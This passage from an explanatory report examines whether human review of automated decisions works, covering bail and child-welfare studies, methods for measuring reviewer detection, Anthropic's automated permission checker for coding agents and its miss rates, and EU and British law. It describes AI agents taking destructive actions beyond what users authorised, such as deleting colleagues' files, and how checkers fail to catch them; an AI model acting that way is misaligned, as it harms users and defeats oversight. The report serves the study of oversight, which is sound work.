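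The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is encouraging but not fully independent, because the social workers who visited the families belonged to the same child-welfare system and may have relied on the same records. The study also couldn't establish what happened to children whose reports nobody investigated.

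The workers need not have realised that any score was wrong, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, and question whether workers hired later would do as well. The workers could make something close to an independent check, while the bail judges mostly read the same report that contained the algorithm's recommendation.

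The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the families the software had wrongly flagged, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. Workers probably fear missing a child in danger much more than the distress an unnecessary investigation can cause a family.

The bail study tested whether people improve on software that works, and the hotline study tested whether they limit the damage when it doesn't, so the two findings are compatible. The same reviewer could fail the first test and pass the second. Suppose reversals add two mistakes per 100 cases when the software is working and prevent 20 per 100 when it is broken. Review would then reduce mistakes overall only if the software were broken more than one-eleventh of the time. If an organisation had another way to detect faults, it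 might do better to let people reverse the software's decisions only when it suspected a fault.

### When people and AI do better together

The bail judges' results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

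On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This gap was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing between options, as bail judges and benefit clerks do. Results were better for tasks such as writing, where people with AI did better on average than the better of the two alone, though the gain was not statistically significant.

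How well people and AI performed together depended largely on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%.

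A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. This is a problem for organisations that use a machine because it is better than their staff, and add a reviewer because it still makes mistakes. The reviewer may correct some of those mistakes but introduce more of her own. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks.

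Laboratory experiments may also understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had experiments in which participants found out the correct answers. A typical participant completed 30 cases in one session with no practice, which left little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable.

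Combined human-AI results were 0.34 standard deviations better in studies with feedback than in those without, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was clearer when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, although that gain was uncertain. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may be responsible.

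Officials who decide about people often get little feedback on whether they were right. A judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, just as a bank may never learn whether a payment it refused was fraudulent. Experience may therefore make the judge more cautious without making her more accurate.

Another approach is to collect the person's and the machine's answers separately and combine them with a formula. Berger and colleagues note that this reliably does better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's newer *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a comparison of medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Combinations of the two were the most accurate. The benefit was greatest for complex questions with many possible answers, so it may be smaller when the only choice is to grant or refuse.

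### What a low reversal rate can mean

If officials reverse only 1% of a system's decisions, the system may be accurate, the officials may be passive, or they may see mistakes but feel unable to correct them. The table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 decisions. For simplicity, every reversal is correct.

| | Wrong decisions by the system | Wrong decisions the reviewers recognise | Reversals | Detection rate |
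|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 12 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| Passive reviewers | 150 | 10 | 10 | 7% |
| Pressure from managers | 150 | 100 | 10 | 7% |

To distinguish the first office from the other two, someone has to independently check a random sample of all the decisions, including those that reviewers approved and nobody appealed. In a sample of 200 from each office, we would expect two or three wrong decisions in the first and about 30 in each of the others. Predictions are harder to check, because a defendant who misses court may still have been a good risk. Researchers need the outcomes of many cases and some way to estimate any missing outcomes, as in the bail study.

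The sample can't distinguish passive reviewers from those under pressure. To tell them apart, the organisation could ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the computer's, and keep these first answers from their managers. If the first answers often differ from the computer's but the final ones rarely do, the reviewers are changing their minds or giving way to pressure. Confidential interviews and managers' own records of the decisions they questioned could help to show which.

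Time records are easier to collect but less informative. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is too short for real examination, whether or not the denials were correct. If the average is ten minutes, reviewers may still have examined the wrong things, and even a careful reviewer may leave a wrong decision in place because she fears her supervisor.

Pressure can come from an election as well as from a manager. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A court that counted only reversals would have recorded fewer before the election, although the judges' decisions were no more accurate.

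A recommendation can also protect an official who follows it from blame. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. When the recommendation was lenient, judges were 30–40% more likely to make a lenient decision in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. Expecting less blame could make judges less afraid to release people, which may be what a court wants, but it also gives officials in any field a reason to follow an automated recommendation they doubt.

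Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, requires clinicians to review denials proposed with AI in its WISeR programme. It could estimate how many of those denials are wrong by having outside clinicians re-examine a random sample.

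## How can human review be tested and strengthened?

Suppose 1% of cases are bad and reviewers never refuse a sound one. A reviewer who catches 90% of the bad cases approves 99.1% of all cases, and one who catches 10% approves 99.9%. The better reviewer stops nine times as many bad cases, but the two approval rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

Even that difference almost disappears if the weaker reviewer also refuses 0.8% of sound cases, perhaps over missing references. Both reviewers then approve about 99.1% of cases, so a manager who watches only approval rates can't tell them apart.

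*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and how demanding the work is, instead of only recording that an approval step exists. Detection is the hardest of these to measure because somebody has to know which cases were bad. An organisation can plant bad cases or have people re-examine a sample of real ones.

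### Planting known errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted cases for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require this. The added images give screeners practice with threats they would otherwise rarely see, and show which screeners miss too many.

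A bank could likewise plant payments, provided a later control stops them from leaving the bank. Anthropic's study of permission prompts was also a planted test.

The precision of the measured detection rate depends on the number of planted cases. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87% (a 95% confidence interval). With 16 of 20 the range is 58% to 92%, and with 320 of 400 it is 76% to 84%. A hundred cases are enough to show whether an office is stopping most errors, but not to rank its staff, because the difference between a reviewer who catches 80 of 100 and one who catches 70 could easily be due to chance.

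Collecting enough results takes time. If one case in 200 is planted and a reviewer handles 200 cases a day, she needs 100 working days to see 100 planted cases. A team of ten together sees 100 in ten days.

Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected threats have visual flaws or appear in implausible places, which could make the method less effective. In an office, reviewers might learn to recognise test payments by their reference format. Managers can plant only the errors they have thought of. A bank that tests its checkers only with extra zeros in payment amounts won't learn whether they would question a supplier's new account number.

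Planting test cases also raises the base rate of bad cases. If one real case in 1,000 is bad, adding one planted bad case in every 200 makes bad cases about six times as common. People tend to catch more of what they see more often, so a short test may overstate how well reviewers normally do. If the organisation plants cases permanently, the test no longer overstates performance, because the test conditions are the normal ones, and reviewers may also catch more real errors.

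Planted errors would probably have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code, some tasks contained an error that made a test visibly fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but an occasional planted error may measure attention without doing much to maintain it.

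### Examining a sample again

Re-examining real cases can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The second examiner should not know the first reviewer's decision, and the sample has to include approvals as well as refusals.

Suppose a reviewer has refused 60 of 10,000 cases, and a second examiner agrees that 45 of the 60 were bad. The examiner then looks at a random 1,000 of the 9,940 approved cases and finds three more bad ones, which suggests about 30 among all the approvals. The estimated detection rate is

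45 / (45 + 30) = 60%

This estimate is rough because it is based on three cases. Allowing for chance, the approvals could contain between about six and 87 bad cases, so the detection rate could be between 34% and 88%. Even if an examiner finds no bad cases among 300 approvals, up to about 1% of all approvals could still be bad.

When bad cases are rare, it makes sense to take more of the sample from large payments or unusual requests, then adjust the calculation so that these don't count too heavily. The examiner will also make mistakes. If she had the same training as the first reviewer and uses the same file, she may miss the same things, which would make the estimated detection rate too high.

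### Timing reviews

Most systems can record how long a reviewer has a case open. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking.

Participants' confidence was a much worse guide. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. An employer that monitored keystrokes might have marked the better reviewers as idle, because participants went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it.

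Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when cases get more complex. Either could mean that reviewers are approving by default, but experienced reviewers also get faster because they know where to look. If the same reviewers still catch planted errors, the shorter times are probably harmless.

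Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. They could easily meet a two-minute minimum per case, for example, by leaving the window open.

### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves and become less able to judge it. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

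The paper lists many remedies but tests none of them. The evidence for them comes from other research, often on different kinds of work.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the machine's answer | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Answer a question about the decision before approving it | Trials of written reasons for prescriptions, not of reviewers |
| Review related actions together | Studies of related designs, with no clear gain in accuracy |
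| Plant known errors | Established practice in airports |
| Limit sessions, take breaks and rotate tasks | Indirect evidence |
| Reward good review and keep it separate from those who gain by approval | Some experimental evidence for individual feedback |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | None yet; a new proposal |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | None yet; a new proposal |

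### Judging first

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, those who judged first were more accurate in both experiments. When the AI was right, those who saw its assessment first did better in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment.

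Whether it is worthwhile for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the machine's answer depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose judging first makes reviewers ten percentage points more accurate when the machine is wrong and one point less accurate when it is right. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 1.2 points. If it is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy falls by 0.45 points. Reviewers can limit this loss by looking at the machine's answer afterwards and reconsidering if it differs from their own.

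Making people commit to an answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for measures that interrupt quick acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, and those may be the people an employer most hopes to change.

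*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes another drawback, which is that in earlier work the most effective measures were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers with a long queue will look for a way round them, as nurses did when they turned independent checks into primed ones. A bank could reserve the requirement for its largest payments, where the extra minutes are easier to justify.

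### Reasons and accountability

*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a trial in which doctors and other clinicians saw a prompt when they ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that might not need one. They had to type a reason, which other staff could read in the patient's record, or the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the order required no reason, which made the safer choice easier than prescribing.

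*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that antibiotic prescribing for infections that didn't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits in a year. But the fall was not significantly associated with the prompts or with either of the other measures in the trial. All the clinicians had taken a training module beforehand, which may explain some of the general improvement. A hospital that had introduced the prompts everywhere at once might have credited them with all of the improvement. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from the prompts, because the trial was a small pilot. A larger trial followed.

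Feedback that compares clinicians with their colleagues has somewhat better support. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that such feedback improved prescribing in four of seven randomised trials, although some trials combined it with other measures. *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting* describes a programme, based largely on peer comparison, that cut inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions by 14.9 percentage points at three busy rural clinics.

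These clinicians were making their own decisions, and the clinics could count their antibiotic prescriptions. The errors that reviewers miss, however, mostly go unseen. If a company ranked its reviewers by how many cases they refused, the reviewers would probably refuse more sound cases as well as more bad ones. Feedback on planted errors would be safer because it rewards catching errors rather than refusing cases.

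In Cymek's experiments, individual feedback restored the effort of people who shared a monitoring task. It may also have helped in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. Every participant got this feedback, though, so practice could explain the improvement.

Accountability also depends on who employs the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should be responsible for giving it, and that organisations drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. A company that employs a physician to review its AI gains when she agrees with the AI, even if she is conscientious.

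### Lighter workloads and rotation

Giving reviewers more time per case would probably reduce default approval, since the patent examiners granted more patents when they had less time. The evidence for breaks and rotation is weaker, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even near the start of a session.

Rotation may be more useful for keeping skills than for relieving tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who often resisted faulty scores, had learned to screen reports before the software arrived. A reviewer who still decides some cases unassisted each week is more likely to keep that ability.

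Reviewers may also do better if they aren't asked to check everything. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, and people who look only for typical mistakes may miss new ones.

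### Whole plans or single steps

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, so reviewing whole plans is an attractive remedy. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and reviewing it interrupts the user once instead of dozens of times. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together.

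People may reject more plans without catching more of the dangerous ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking records of what an agent had done. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the new display made them more accurate.

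Watching each step live has its own problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision improved results, mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they found the split screen tiring to follow, and watching the agent made them less aware of the manipulation.

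A plan also can't include everything the agent will do. A user may sensibly approve a plan to "delete old test files" without knowing that the agent will count a colleague's files among them. So the agent needs to stop again for approval before any irreversible action. Showing the user all the changes afterwards is fine for edits she can undo, but too late for a deleted database.

### Replacing the reviewer with a checker

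Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated checker, an AI model that decides whether the agent's action may go ahead. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the checker blocked and stopped six that it allowed.

Requiring approval from both the checker and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

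A checker has other advantages over people. Its detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted, and its makers can rerun thousands of planted cases after every change. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with invented attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

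In the earlier version described in Anthropic's article, the checker doesn't review harmless actions, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project. Every other action goes through a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and a slower second check covers whatever the first one flags. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

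That version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

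The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore excluded actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a checker to notice.

### Comparing harm on real projects

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

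This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all ten in each. If they flagged 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 with the checker, the seriously harmful sessions would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and those figures would help to rule this out.

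Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it was. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and an AI model graded the harm. The result is consistent with the checker being safer, but it wouldn't be convincing without the controlled study.

### Limits the checker doesn't know

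Checkers do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant than when commands are clearly dangerous, as they were in the controlled study. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Its checker missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits it never examined. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the sound ones, so it was about as likely to block a sound action as a bad one. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's because the tests covered a different kind of work.

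In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions the checker approved | Authorised actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
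| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rows don't rank the checkers fairly. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Misses fell sharply for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The main problem was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a limit the request didn't mention. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke wasn't in the request or in anything else the agent had read.

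Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent was allowed to touch. On the same actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete. A user in a hurry will forget some limits. Yan's participants, who wrote standing rules for an agent, mostly chose to have it ask them each time. But a company can write down once who owns which files and apply the rule to everyone, which is more realistic than expecting each user to remember it in every request.

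### When agent and checker think alike

A checker adds little if it misunderstands requests in the same way as the agent. In all three products, the same company supplied the agent and checker models, and in Qwen Code they were the same model. If the agent reads "clean up" as permission to delete a colleague's files, a similar model may well agree. Human double-checks have the same dependence problem, and even a good checker can miss most of the first person's errors.

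Hiding the agent's explanations protects the checker from persuasion, but it doesn't give the checker a different understanding of the request from the agent's. The high miss rates on ambiguous tasks don't prove that the models share errors, because an independent checker would also have failed without the missing rules. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much the errors overlapped.

A company could test whether its agent and checker share errors by giving the agent's real mistakes to that checker and to one from another developer. If the outside checker caught many that the company's own checker missed, but did no better on planted errors written by people, shared errors would be the likely reason. Using two developers' models might then be worth the extra cost, though models trained on much the same text could still miss the same mistakes.

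### Saving people for the actions that matter

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It warned in its earlier article that the checker could be worse than a user's own careful review of every action. The user may also have information the checker lacks, such as which files belong to a colleague or whether customers depend on a database.

Limiting review to these actions gives reviewers time to examine each one carefully. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, spending ten seconds on each takes almost three hours. If only ten of them could do serious, irreversible damage, spending ten minutes on each of those ten takes an hour and 40 minutes. The organisation should choose these actions by how much damage they could do, not by how uncertain the checker is, because the checker may be wrong even when its confidence is high.

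Claude Code currently also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This stops an agent from retrying indefinitely, but it leaves the user to review a run of disputed actions when she may have stopped following the work.

A human reviewer improves safety only by catching errors that the automated checker misses. Suppose the checker misses 11% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 5% of those, 10.5% of dangerous actions still get through, compared with 4.4% if the reviewer catches 60%. To measure the reviewer's catch rate, a company should plant errors that its checker has already approved.

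## Does the law distinguish real review from nominal review?

None of the main European rules on human review sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make oversight possible, while data protection law in the EU and Britain depends on whether a person or a machine really made the decision. Under both, a regulator has the difficult job of proving that a reviewer who approved a case did not examine it.

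### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, lending and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Developers can build the safeguards into the software or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

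As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

A requirement to be aware of automation bias is weak, because people can know about the bias and still lack the time or authority to resist it. Many of the Polish clerks who changed just under 1% of results already distrusted their software. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the causes of the bias don't match how the AI Act divides responsibility. The developer designs the screen, but the employer decides how many cases reviewers get and whether they can work more slowly without being penalised.

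Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises it, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

A developer may have complied with Article 14 even if the reviewer approves everything, since the system allowed her to refuse. The court in the Choice Escrow case similarly judged the security procedures a bank offered, including one the customer had declined. A regulator could reply that oversight has to be effective, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

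Nobody has to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2026 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

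### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires dual authorisation for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a list of names. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person rule applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law establishes that it is disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely to be major users of this software, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception could remove the protection where people need it most.

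The word "separately" makes Article 14(5) stronger than an ordinary requirement for two signatures. But the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer, and both start from the machine's proposed match. A second checker who is influenced by the first will catch far fewer false matches than an independent one, yet the log would show two names in both cases.

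### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

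A company might try to avoid Article 22 by placing a person between the machine and the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

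The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

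The result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might not count as a decision if a lender regularly approved people who scored badly. The case involved two separate companies, but a court could reason similarly about a reviewer who nearly always follows her own employer's software.

This approach is easier for regulators because they only need to know how strongly the outcome depends on the score, not how many decisions were wrong. But they can't tell from a high refusal rate whether a bank is careless or is careful and has an accurate score, since both kinds of bank will turn down nearly everyone who scores badly.

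### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). They allow most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. But organisations must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards"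 (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

Under draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026), a reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, be able to influence the decision, and have the authority to change it. She also needs training in how the system works. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot-checks are not enough, and organisations should record how the reviewer was involved.

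The details could still change. In August 2026 the ICO was preparing a statutory code of practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The ICO has already used this approach to examine recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their software only supported managers' decisions, but that the evidence indicated the software was making them. In its case study, software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

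Overall reversal rates would not reveal this problem. Suppose the software rates 100 of 1,000 candidates green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and turns down 60 of them, then rejects all 700 red candidates without reading theirs. She appears independent because she disagreed with the software about most of the candidates it favoured, but nobody considered the 700 red applications.

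EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the British rules leave a loophole when a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. The draft guidance treats rubber-stamping as no human involvement, which formally closes the loophole. But an organisation can still claim that a person reviewed each case, and avoid the safeguards unless somebody disproves the claim.

Under the draft guidance, if software decides most cases alone and escalates only the doubtful ones to a person, the rest are solely automated. An organisation that wants to avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions has to review every case, which may leave too little time for each. If a manager has 20 hours to review 2,000 applications, each gets 36 seconds. The employer could instead admit that the software decides, provide the safeguards, and use the 20 hours to give 40 people who object half an hour each. That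 would be more honest and probably more useful to those 40, but it would do nothing for people who never object. There may be many of them, since very few customers appealed against American insurers' denials.

For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act sets a much lower standard. A decision falls outside the rules on entirely automated processing if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

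### The case against requiring a human

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that human oversight policies for these algorithms require people to do something the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable algorithm may win approval for it by promising that an official will check the results. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and evaluate it, then submit the proposal for democratic review.

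Much of the evidence supports his first point. An estimated 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. His second point is harder to test, because it requires knowing which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human review.

Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can end up taking the blame when an automated system fails, and she calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch publication from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites her argument and warns organisations against using oversight to deflect accountability. A reviewer with ten seconds per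 case could easily be blamed in this way, because every approval carries her name rather than that of the person who set her workload.

Supporters of human review argue, among other things, that people can sometimes handle exceptions well, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when the software showed them scores that were too low. But those workers had heard the call and could look up the records, so the argument is much weaker when a reviewer sees only the machine's summary.

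Appeals are a better use of human reviewers because the person who objects can supply information the machine never had. For example, a patient might show that a doctor entered the wrong diagnosis code. The reviewer can then examine more than the original recommendation.

The argument from responsibility is that somebody should have to explain a decision to the person it affects and answer for it, even if a machine is more accurate. This is a good reason to name a responsible official, but that official doesn't have to be the person who approves each decision. The manager who chose the software and set the time allowed for review has more control over how many mistakes get through.

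A rule could also require evidence that review works before an organisation may rely on it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. This answers much of Green's objection, since an agency could no longer defend a bad system by adding an untested reviewer. The TechDispatch publication comes close to this position by defining meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, but it does not interpret the law. The ICO's criteria concern what the reviewer does, so a bail judge who reads the report and has full authority to disagree could satisfy most of them and still make worse decisions than the algorithm.

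### The Commission's experiment

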